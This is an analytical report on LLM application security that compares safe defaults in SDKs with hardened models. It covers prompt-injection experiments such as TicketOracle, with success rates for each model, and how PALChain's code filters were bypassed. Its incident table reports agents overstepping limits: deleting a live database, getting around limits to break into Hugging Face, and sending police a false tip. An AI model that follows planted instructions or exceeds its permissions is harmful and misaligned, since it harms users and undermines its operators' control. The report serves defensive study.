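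Terminals need the same care as browsers because they treat certain character sequences as commands instead of printing them. Invicti notes that OWASP's 2026 entry on output handling now covers terminals too. The remedy for display is well known, but NVIDIA's testers still find applications that lack it.

### When the model writes the query

Encoding cannot help if the receiving program is meant to act on the model's text. For example, Shen and colleagues explain that LlamaIndex's module for turning questions into database queries extracted the query from the model's reply and ran it without checking it. A command to delete a table therefore ran just like a request for total sales.

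Parameterised queries do not solve this problem, because they protect only queries that a programmer writes, and here the model writes the query. Besides a read-only account, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend restricting queries to a list of permitted tables and using code to analyse each query and reject destructive ones.

In another LlamaIndex flaw, a component that searched documents in a DuckDB database pasted the user's search text directly into a query written by LlamaIndex's own programmers. An attacker could go on to take full control of the machine without misleading any model. This flaw looks at least as bad as the other, but a parameterised query removes it completely.

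Template engines, which fill in the blanks of a web page, also let builders keep instructions separate from data. In one documented case, an application passed the model's answer to the engine Jinja2 as a template, so Jinja2 carried out any instructions in it. The builder could have kept the template fixed and inserted the answer as a value.

Even a harmless query can return harmful text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a study by Pedro and colleagues in which someone added a misleading record to a database of job advertisements. When a user later asked about vacancies, the chatbot read the record and replied that there were none. Giving the chatbot read-only access would not have prevented this, because it only had to read the record.

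### Why PALChain's filters failed

LangChain's PALChain module answered logic and arithmetic questions by having a model write a Python program and then running it. This was useful because programs do long calculations more reliably than language models. At first, PALChain ran whatever the model wrote, including commands that could wipe the server's disk.

After researchers reported this in 2023, LangChain's developers added code that analysed each program before running it and rejected certain imports and functions. Researchers got past the check with a built-in function that also loads modules but was not on the list, so the developers added it. Researchers then used Python's introspection features, which let a program examine its own objects, to reach the forbidden functions from an ordinary piece of text without naming them in a way the check recognised. The developers banned some of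 those features too.

By then, one of LangChain's developers had concluded that a filter of this kind was "impossible to guarantee" and had retitled the latest patch to avoid claiming that it fixed the problem. LangChain also moved PALChain into a package for experimental ideas, so that nobody would mistake it for "production-ready code". The move warned builders but did not contain the programs that PALChain ran.

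The filters failed because Python offers too many ways to do the same thing, and a program can assemble the name of a forbidden function while it runs. A list of permitted operations can work if the language is small enough. For example, if PALChain had accepted only numbers and the four arithmetic operations, its developers could have checked every program completely. But PALChain could then have solved only the simplest problems it was built for.

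A builder who needs general-purpose code therefore has to isolate it so that a harmful program can do little damage, but few builders do. Across the 221 flaws in the Fudan study, developers used filtering 93 times and isolation twice. Many of those flaws were ordinary ones that a filter can fix, such as unchecked file paths. But 24 of the 43 failed repairs were filters that attackers could bypass.

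The usual method of isolation is a container, which gives a program its own restricted view of the computer. Shen and colleagues point out that creating a new container for every session is impractical for a service with millions of users. Containers also suit only tasks whose effects can stay inside them, such as drawing a chart from sales figures. An agent that updates a customer database has to change something outside the container. Someone also has to decide what the container can access. If it holds the sales figures and has internet access, a hostile program inside it can send the figures out without escaping the container.

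Shen and colleagues suggest splitting a general code tool into separate tools for fetching, processing and displaying data. The builder could then let the fetching tool use the network but not run generated code, and let the processing tool run code without network access. The builder would still need to encode the results before they reach a browser.

### The TicketOracle experiment

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian measured how much the choice of model matters when the application is at fault. They ran the tests in April 2026 and published the paper in August. They built TicketOracle, a site whose assistant answers questions about concerts using a single tool that fetches any web address the model supplies. The same computer ran an administrative service that accepted requests only from that computer, so the assistant's tool could reach the service even though outsiders could not.

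In four scenarios, the attacker typed a request into the chat, trying to find out whether a program was listening at an internal address, to read users' personal records, to delete or change records, or to make those changes through an address that returned an empty reply. In the remaining scenario, he planted the instruction in a concert review, and an innocent user then asked what people thought of the concert. The table shows how many of ten trials succeeded. Only the last column covers trials in which the system prompt contained security rules.

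| Model | Probe internal address | Read user records | Change records | Change records, empty reply | Planted review, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

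Of the 280 direct attempts, 143 succeeded. Although the application was the same each time, Llama carried out every request, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 carried out none. GPT-oss never revealed users' records but changed records every time, so a builder who tested it only for leaks would have thought it safe.

The ten trials are not independent, because each set took place in a single conversation and the model could see its earlier answers. Claude's refusals shrank from long explanations to almost single words as the same request was repeated. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also used simple attacks and did not refine them for each model, so the scores of zero do not show that a determined attacker would fail.

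The rules in the system prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse any others. With these rules, every model resisted all four direct attacks. But the planted review succeeded against Llama in all ten trials, up from six without the rules. Against GPT-oss, its successes fell from five to none, and the other five models resisted it with and without the rules. For the trials with the rules, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also added a false notice to the review saying that the list of permitted addresses had grown, so the result for Llama doesn't prove that the rules backfired.

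A list in the prompt works only if the model applies it, so Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply only an event's name and that the application check the name and build the address. They also recommend blocking the assistant's requests to internal addresses and requiring a login for the administrative service. They did not test these changes, but a tool that accepts only concert names could not have carried out any of the 143 successful requests, even with Llama.

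The experiment also supports hardening, since a builder who made the mistake but happened to choose GPT-5.2 would have escaped these attacks. But that builder would have had no sign that anything was wrong, and might later have switched to a cheaper model.

### Why OWASP ranks output handling lower

Improper output handling fell to tenth place on OWASP's 2026 list, but this does not mean that such incidents have become rarer, because OWASP has no earlier ranking of incidents to compare with.

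Invicti's explanation, that other risks became more urgent, fits excessive agency and unbounded consumption, which both rose in the ranking. It fits less well with hidden context exposure and with vector and embedding weaknesses, which each dropped a place but still ranked above output handling. Both were far rarer than output handling flaws in the GitHub advisories that Shifat and colleagues classified.

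Output handling's fall from fifth to tenth more likely reflects voters' priorities than a low incident count, because votes counted three times as much as incidents. If voters had still ranked it fifth, a low incident count would probably not have pushed it to tenth, though it might have if the scores in the middle of the list were very close.

Voters may also have started to call the same attacks by other names. Ravia, for instance, thinks EchoLeak is best classified as indirect prompt injection, although encoding Copilot's answer would have stopped it.

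## What builders do about security, and whether defaults change it

A builder who leaves out a well-known safeguard, such as encoding an agent's answers, may never have thought of it or may have decided against it. A safe default protects a builder who didn't think of the safeguard, but one who doesn't want it can switch it off. Researchers have found both kinds of builder by studying builders' code, prompts and opinions.

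### What builders put in their code

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars in May 2026. They looked for safeguards in each project's code, settings, documentation and tests. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on the host computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation, 103 had a sandbox or other isolation, and 98 had rules about what the agent may do.

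However, a safeguard often covered only one of several routes to the same action. An agent might ask before running a command in an interactive session, for example, but run it without asking in an automatic mode. Tests that would reveal such gaps were much less common than ordinary software tests:

| Kind of test | Projects, out of 157 |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 |
| Security or safety tests | 95 |
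| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team exercises | 78 |
| Prompt injection or other adversarial tests | 8 |

In 45 projects, the reviewers found a way for untrusted text to influence a later sensitive action. Their figures imply that only one of the 45 had an adversarial test. The other 44 could switch to a model that follows planted instructions and still pass all their tests.

These counts show that a safeguard exists but don't measure whether it works. Dai and colleagues also did not measure how often their reviewers agreed with each other.

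*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found that human approval was far less common. The study used a language model to classify 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers, and checked the model's accuracy on 50 applications labelled by hand. Only 37.2% of the applications required a person to approve a tool call before it ran. More of them, 77.2%, had a list of enabled servers or tools, while 20.0% had neither control.

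The two studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. Dai and colleagues accepted any approval or authorisation, including a login on a programming interface, while Majeed and colleagues required a step that holds the tool call until the user responds. In addition, about a fifth of the MCP applications were tools for building and testing other AI software, where approval may matter less.

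The MCP standard specifies how applications and servers exchange messages, but not whether a person should approve a tool call. Builders had to decide that for themselves, and their decisions varied widely. If the official SDKs held every tool call for approval by default, the change could reach the 81.1% of applications that relied on an official SDK to exchange messages, though nobody knows how many builders would leave the default on.

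Some designs are safe only where the builder expects to run them. *Rising Fast, Prone to Risk* (Gomez-Rangel, Vazquez and colleagues, 2025) examined 89 popular open-source applications that depend on language models. Fewer than a quarter had access control. All 89 could run for a single user, and a program on one person's laptop has little need to tell users apart. But 37 also supported several users, and at least two of those had no access control. Another application, ChuanhuChatGPT, kept conversations in local files, so a user on a shared server might be able to find other people's conversations.

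All three samples consist of open-source projects. Private code like the kettle shop's may be better or worse.

### What builders write in their prompts

Builders can also put security rules in the system prompt. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 companies, including model providers. About 58% of the words concerned tools and procedures, and 0.2% told the model how to treat instructions in untrusted text. In a smaller set of representative prompts, 35 of the companies used at least one defence against prompt injection, but most of the 35 only told the model to keep its prompt secret, which does not protect a customer whose agent reads a review containing planted instructions.

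The percentages are rough, since most of the prompts came from unverified leaks and the program that sorted the text was right about only 35 of 48 test passages. A low word count is also weak evidence of neglect, because one sentence may be enough, and a builder who checks refunds in code doesn't need to mention them in the prompt.

More seriously, a written rule can look firmer than it is. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) studied 481 public files in which programmers give Claude Code standing instructions. A language model picked out 870 security rules and compared them with Claude Code's built-in controls, and two security practitioners checked a sample. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be.

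For example, a programmer can tell Claude Code never to run "npm publish", the command that releases a package to the public, and a built-in control can block that exact command. But no built-in control can enforce a rule against putting customer secrets in logs, because enforcing it requires judging what counts as a secret. The programmer writes both rules as ordinary sentences in the same file and gets no sign that a control is available only for the first.

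Yan did not check whether programmers had turned on the available controls, so built-in controls may enforce even fewer of the rules. Programmers can also write their own checks, such as a scan for passwords before each change. Leaving out such a scan may be an integration mistake, but it is more forgivable than ignoring an existing setting.

### Who builders think is responsible

Few researchers have asked builders about prompt injection or about who should prevent it. In the closest study, *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 agent developers at IBM about risks of every kind. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to fall outside their job. One developer's agent depended on another team's tool, which had a vulnerability that was "not a priority" for that team, so the developer's team had to work around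 it.

More of the developers mentioned drawbacks of safeguards. Twenty-two said that safeguards added engineering work, and 12 described a trade-off with the agent's performance. One said that "the more you limit these tools," the less people value the agent. These developers knew about the safeguards and were weighing them against other goals. They may be more aware of risk than most builders, because Lee and colleagues recruited only people at one large company who had already worked on risk.

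*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that developers often use vague prompts to leave security to the model, or leave it to users who cannot judge the risk. It recommends ready-made sandboxes that a builder can add with a simple call.

One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing from the deployer's side, accepted the main responsibility for privacy and security but expected providers to supply "safe defaults and technical safeguards". This is a single opinion from a study of 272 experts and doesn't show how many builders agree.

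### Experiments with older software

A direct test of safe defaults would give builders the same task with different agent SDKs and compare the results. No such experiment seems to exist, so the best evidence comes from older kinds of software.

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, gave encryption tasks to 256 Python programmers, each of whom used one of five libraries. Some libraries were deliberately simple and made choices such as the encryption method for the programmer, which prevented insecure choices of that kind. But programmers still struggled to write secure or even working code because documentation was poor and features such as secure key storage were missing. In about a fifth of the working solutions, the programmer believed that insecure code was secure.

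Adam Shostack, a security engineer, wrote on the Shostack + Friends Blog that testing had found serious problems even where a library's designers had considered usability. An agent SDK could also easily lack a feature that builders need. For example, if it required approval for refunds but gave the builder no way to send the approval request to a clerk, the builder might show the request to the customer instead.

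Experiments on password storage tested whether programmers would use a safe option that they had to choose for themselves. A website should add random data, called a salt, to each password and store only a scrambled form of the result, so that a thief cannot easily recover the password. For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Alena Naiakshina and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to write code that stores users' passwords. Half used a framework with a ready-made function for storing them securely, and half used one without. The researchers told only some of the students that security mattered, and none of the rest stored the passwords securely, even with the ready-made function.

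Students often said they would have taken more care if they had been working for a company. *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova et al., 2019) tested this explanation on freelance developers. The researchers posed as a client who wanted a social networking site (The Register, 2019). Only 15 of the 43 developers salted the passwords (Sophos News, 2019), and the researchers found 16 examples of code obviously copied from the web.

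These results are discouraging for SDKs that make protection optional, as Microsoft's Agent Framework does with tool approval. A builder who hasn't thought about planted reviews has no reason to look for the option.

Warning builders when they make a security mistake can help them fix it. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues made a cryptographic library show advice when a programmer used it insecurely. In their experiment with 53 participants, 73% of those who saw the advice fixed their code.

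AI coding tools, which now write much of builders' code, also do better when the prompt mentions security. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), an experiment on 400 web applications written by two such tools, adding one paragraph of security requirements to the prompt reduced reported security findings by about a third. Builders still have to know to include those requirements, so the study recommends that organisations put the paragraph in their standard templates.

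Google went further with script injection by removing the unsafe option from ordinary code. In its web frameworks, functions that put content on a page accept only a special type of value, which programmers can normally create only through code that encodes or checks the text. If a programmer passes in an ordinary string, the program fails to compile. Exceptions need a security review. Google's engineers report that script injection has become rare in applications built this way.

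Unlike the students, who could finish their task without the secure function, Google's programmers must use the safe type to finish theirs. Google can require this because it controls its frameworks and reviews its programmers' code. An SDK maker that did the same might lose builders to a more permissive competitor.

### How far the comparison with web security holds

Google's method relies on HTML's formal grammar. A browser uses fixed rules to decide where a tag begins, so encoded text cannot create a script tag. English has no such rules for where an instruction begins. The sentence "Claims for broken kettles need a photograph" is a rule when the shop writes it but only a remark when a reviewer does.

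The lesson applies almost completely to displaying answers, because the model's text still goes to a browser. It also applies to permissions that depend on exact values. An SDK could offer a tool type that always takes the customer's identity from the login session, as Quarkslab's repair did. But Yan's results suggest a limit, since most of the rules programmers wrote for Claude Code did not match a fixed control.

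The lesson applies only in part to separating instructions from data. An SDK could give retrieved text its own type and reject any attempt to insert it into a developer message, much as Google's frameworks reject ordinary strings. This would prevent the mistake in seven of the website plugins, which gave product pages the system role. But the type can guarantee only that text is labelled correctly, and a model may still follow instructions in a correctly labelled review, whereas a browser will not run a correctly encoded script. Correct labels would have prevented very little for a builder using the Qwen model that did so badly in HiddenLayer's tests.

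The comparison with passwords is also limited because nearly every website should store passwords the same way, so a library's author can choose the method in advance. A sensible refund limit depends on the shop, so an SDK maker cannot know it. The SDK could force builders to choose a limit by setting it to zero until they do, but they might still choose a bad one.

### Defaults that builders keep and defaults they switch off

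Builders often keep default settings that don't interfere with their work. Website chatbot owners mostly stayed close to the plugin maker's prompt templates. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) warns that insecure defaults in tools for running models often spread to other software without anyone examining them.

Builders behave differently when a safe default blocks something they want. Some models on sharing sites such as Hugging Face need to run their own Python code to work. Hugging Face's library blocks this code by default, and programmers must turn on an option called "trust_remote_code" to run it. The code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the programmer runs, so a malicious model could steal passwords or open the machine to an attacker.

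*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined about 45,000 model repositories with custom code across five sharing sites. It also examined more than 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what running such code implies. A builder who wants to use one of these models has to trust all of its code or give up the model.

A default is easier to tolerate if users can relax it for one purpose. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how OpenCode allows this. If a user permanently approves the command that records changes in the version-control program Git, OpenCode still asks before running other Git commands.

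OpenCode allows most actions inside the project folder by default and does not use the operating system to isolate the agent. OpenAI's Codex takes the opposite approach. OpenCode also has a second version of its permission system that denies actions by default.

Some builders will refuse even a well-designed safeguard. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026), which examines applications that delegate decisions to AI models, finds that developers may choose to leave flaws in place. They may avoid stricter checks because these would reject legitimate requests or interrupt an automatic process. The shop might switch off refund approval for the same reason.

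With a safe default, the shop could still switch approval off, but its code would contain a line doing so, which a reviewer or an automatic scanner could search for. When protection is off by default, the code looks the same whether the builder accepted the risk or never thought of it.

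## Which remedy would have prevented the recorded harm

Most of the attacks on agents covered so far were demonstrations, in which researchers showed they could take a customer's data or an employee's email and then told the company. A remedy that blocks every demonstrated attack may still prevent little harm if real attackers use different methods.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Google searched the public web for planted instructions and published the results in April 2026. It used an archive of two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek explains that the researchers looked for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms. Google found that false alarms were very common because research papers and articles about prompt injection often contain examples of it.

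The genuine prompt injections Google found included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, tricks to improve a site's search ranking and some malicious attacks. A small number were meant to make the agent send out data. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026), Google did not see "significant amounts of advanced attacks" and inferred that attackers were not yet using researchers' methods at scale. The article also reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

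These are counts of attempts, not losses, because agents may never have read the instructions on these pages, let alone obeyed them. The search also left out social media and could not cover private email or support tickets, where the researchers who attacked Copilot and the Supabase assistant put their instructions. An attacker who wants one company's files has little reason to post instructions in public.

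Through its own monitoring, Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, has found instructions planted on websites. One case was the first it had seen of text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Narrower permissions would do little against that trick, because it exploits only the power to approve advertisements, which the reviewer needs to do its job.

Palo Alto sells protection against such attacks. So does Forcepoint, which published similar evidence in the same week as Google. Google's interest is more mixed because it sells agents that these attacks target and benefits if customers think the risk is manageable.

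### How many recorded flaws attackers use

Attacks on software flaws are better documented, because security firms watch for them. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that time. The ratio fell from 1.9% a year earlier because people published many more flaws, not because attackers lost interest. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the ratio was still about 1.4% in November, when the number of flaws published that year passed 100,000. Since the ratio held steady while the total grew, attackers are using more flaws.

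At that rate, attackers would have used about three of the 221 flaws in the Fudan study. This is only an illustration, because the 1.4% covers all kinds of software. VulnCheck also sells information about which flaws attackers use, so it benefits when companies decide that counting flaws is not enough.

AI products accounted for almost 6% of the 495 flaws, or just under 30 (CyberScoop, 2026). *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that these products included model-building tools and systems for distributing computing work, as well as agents. Content management systems, which run ordinary websites, accounted for 163.

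*Pwning the AI Stack*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, looks most closely at Langflow, a program for assembling agents. One of Langflow's flaws let an outsider write files anywhere on the server without having to mislead a model. Langflow logged visitors in automatically by default, so an attacker needed no password, according to The Executive Brief's *Langflow, LangGraph, LangChain get exploited via basic bugs, not "AI risk"*. About 7,000 Langflow servers were open to the internet. In June VulnCheck confirmed that attackers had used the flaw, though they seemed to have written only test files. It was the third Langflow flaw that attackers used in 2026, and an Iranian state-sponsored group had used one of the others.

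### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. This is the largest loss connected with an AI tool and also the hardest to interpret. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the claim.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But the hackers had already learned what work the engineer and several colleagues did (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). In September they lured a second engineer with a fake job interview and a coding test that contained malware.

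On 20 October the hackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the computers of the first engineer and a third engineer. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they found a token on the first engineer's computer that let its holder deploy software. Nine days later they logged in to the third engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials and ran a program that drained the wallets. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

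The published accounts do not explain what the AI tool was for, what it had access to or how the hackers used it. They may have given it commands from the second engineer's computer. Training the model to distrust planted text would not have helped in that case, because the commands would have looked like ordinary requests from an employee. Only narrower access would have helped. If the hackers instead planted text for the tool to read, a model with that training might have refused to follow it. The hackers might also have reached the other computers without the tool.

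Constantin writes that the hackers used the tool "to take control of the exchange's wallets", but according to the chronology in the same article, they used it on two engineers' systems nine days before the theft. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. It may have done so because the tool had too much access, but a company would probably rebuild any internal system that hackers had used.

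Ori Segal, who runs a security firm, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that every other step was conventional and that one relied on an over-broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Segal's main advice is to run strangers' code only on a disposable virtual machine, which would have contained the malware in the coding test whatever the AI tool could do.

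Because the theft was so large, any estimate of the money lost through AI agents depends mostly on whether it includes Binance.

### The incidents compared

The table covers the main incidents and demonstrations from earlier sections, plus Langflow and Binance. "Resistant model" means a model that reliably ignores planted instructions. "Safe default" means a protective setting that applies without anyone having to choose it. "Either" means that each remedy alone would have prevented the harm.

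| Case | Loss | What would probably have stopped it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance theft | $6.3 billion | Unclear | The AI tool's part is unknown |
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | Yes | Safe default | Separate test data; no hostile text to resist |
| Coding assistant leaks passwords during a review | Yes | Safe default | An account without access to them; no hostile text |
| Developers publish passwords that Claude Code saved | Yes | Safe default | Saving approvals outside the project; no hostile text |
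| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Neither | The agents got around existing limits, with no outside attacker |
| Claude attacks real targets in misconfigured tests | Yes | Unclear | Blocking the network by default helps only if the setup error leaves the block in place |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | Minor | Safe default | A browsing tool that cannot submit forms |
| Attacks on Langflow servers | None known | Safe default | Requiring a login; no model to mislead |
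| Chatbot reveals strangers' orders | Unknown | Safe default | A look-up tied to the customer's login |
| Supabase assistant copies tokens into a ticket | Demonstration | Either | Ignoring the ticket's instructions, or a key limited to tickets |
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | Either | Ignoring the email's instructions, or encoding the answer |
| SearchLeak | Demonstration | Safe default | Encoding the answer; the instruction looked like the user's own |
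| DeepSeek's page runs a script | Demonstration | Either | Ignoring the file's instructions, or encoding the answer |
| Another extension controls Claude for Chrome | Demonstration | Neither | The request looked genuine, and Anthropic's own code lacked a check |
| Claude Code leaks keys through an approved command | Demonstration | Either | Ignoring the code file's instructions, or a shorter approved list |
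| Planted text enters ChatGPT's memory | Demonstration | Either | Ignoring the text, or asking the user before saving it |
| One agent takes over others on Google's platform | Demonstration | Safe default | A permission limited to one agent |
| Forged histories in website chatbots | Demonstration | Safe default | Keeping the history on a server; the forged messages had a trusted role |
| Planted record hides job vacancies | Demonstration | Resistant model | The chatbot only had to read the record |

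These entries are judgements, and someone else could reasonably change several of them. The sample is also small and unrepresentative, because security firms publicise what they can demonstrate and companies seldom disclose a loss they can keep private.

By this estimate, a safe default would probably have stopped 14 of the 19 cases, and a resistant model would probably have stopped six. Seven cases involved a known loss, however small. A safe default would probably have stopped four of these, and none of the seven clearly depended on a model following planted text.

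However, this comparison makes defaults look better than they are. It is easy to name the setting that would have blocked an incident after it has happened, and the table leaves out the useful work that the same setting would have blocked. Replit's users lose little when test data is kept separate, but a browsing tool that cannot submit forms cannot book a flight, so many builders would turn that default off.

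The result also depends on defining a better model narrowly, as one that resists planted text. In five of the seven cases with a loss, the agent overstepped without any outside attacker: the deleted database, the code review, the false tip and the two sets of tests. A model that also respected limits might have stopped all five. That would raise the total for a better model from six cases to 11, including most of those with a loss. Some models already use needlessly powerful tools far less often than others, so providers can probably improve this too. In the cases recorded so far, training a model to stay within its task would have prevented more harm than training it to resist prompt injection. That could change if attackers adopt the methods that Google found little sign of in April.

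### Reach, speed and failure

Hardening a model protects every application that calls it, except those whose builders stay on an older version. But the protection is only probabilistic, and the provider has to keep working at it because attackers adapt. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says prompt injection is not a problem one can "solve" and move on from.

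A new version of an SDK protects only the applications whose builders install it, but it can rule out a whole class of mistakes in those applications. If Langflow required a login, an outsider without a password could not reach the function that writes files. But a stricter default can break existing applications, which gives their builders a reason to put off the upgrade. An SDK maker can avoid this by applying the default only to new projects, but then existing ones stay exposed.

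Delaying an upgrade is risky once a flaw is public. Poireault reports VulnCheck's finding that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. For 23% of the exploited flaws, evidence of attacks dated from the day of publication or earlier, so even a builder who upgraded immediately could have been too late. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports a much shorter time from the security firm Rapid7. The two firms must be counting differently, since a median of 80 days means that attackers exploited fewer than half of VulnCheck's flaws within a week. On either count, a builder who upgrades twice a year will often be too late.

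A company can avoid much of this delay by running the default on its own servers, as the maker of the most popular chatbot plugin did when it took over storing the conversation histories. Such a default reaches as many applications as a model update and is as reliable as a fixed rule. But if it is too strict, every application that depends on the old behavior breaks on the same day. It also covers only what passes through the server, so a model provider cannot use it to encode the answers on the kettle shop's website.

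Defaults and hardened models also fail differently. An attacker who finds a route that a default does not cover can use it every time, as happened with Microsoft's list of approved sites. A hardened model may follow one planted instruction and refuse the next nine. It also gives some protection against attacks that no SDK maker foresaw, while a default protects only against the mistake its designer had in mind.

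### Using both remedies

Hardening lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, while narrower permissions lower the loss when one does. If attackers make n attempts, each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, and each success costs L on average, the expected loss is

n × p × L.

The two remedies act on different factors, so their effects multiply. In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts to get improper refunds from a shop, and each remedy reduces its factor to a tenth.

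| Remedy | Chance of success per attempt | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $500 | $10,000 |
| Hardened model | 0.2% | $500 | $1,000 |
| Narrower permissions | 2% | $50 | $1,000 |
| Both | 0.2% | $50 | $100 |

Together the two remedies cut the loss from $10,000 to $100. Whichever is applied first saves $9,000, and the other saves only $900 more. A shop that has already capped its refunds therefore has little reason to pay much extra for a more resistant model. If each successful attack cost $5 million instead of $500, the second remedy would save $9 million, and a company would have good reason to use both.

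The average also doesn't show the worst case. If the attempts are independent, the shop still has about an 86% chance of at least one successful attack with the hardened model alone. The shop can absorb a $500 loss, but an exchange that could lose billions in one attack has to care more about the largest possible loss, which hardening does not reduce.

A limit on losses works only if it applies to every payment. Binance suspended withdrawals after detecting the theft, but this did not stop all the transfers, the last of which came nearly four hours after the first. The hackers had manipulated the account's authorisations, and Binance had to create new procedures to revoke them, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

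The multiplication also assumes that people don't change their behavior in response to the remedies. Attackers may make more attempts if refunds are capped, and a builder who trusts a hardened model may give it more power. If the shop in the example adopted the hardened model and then relaxed its limits until each success cost $10,000, its expected loss would be $20,000, twice as much as with neither remedy.
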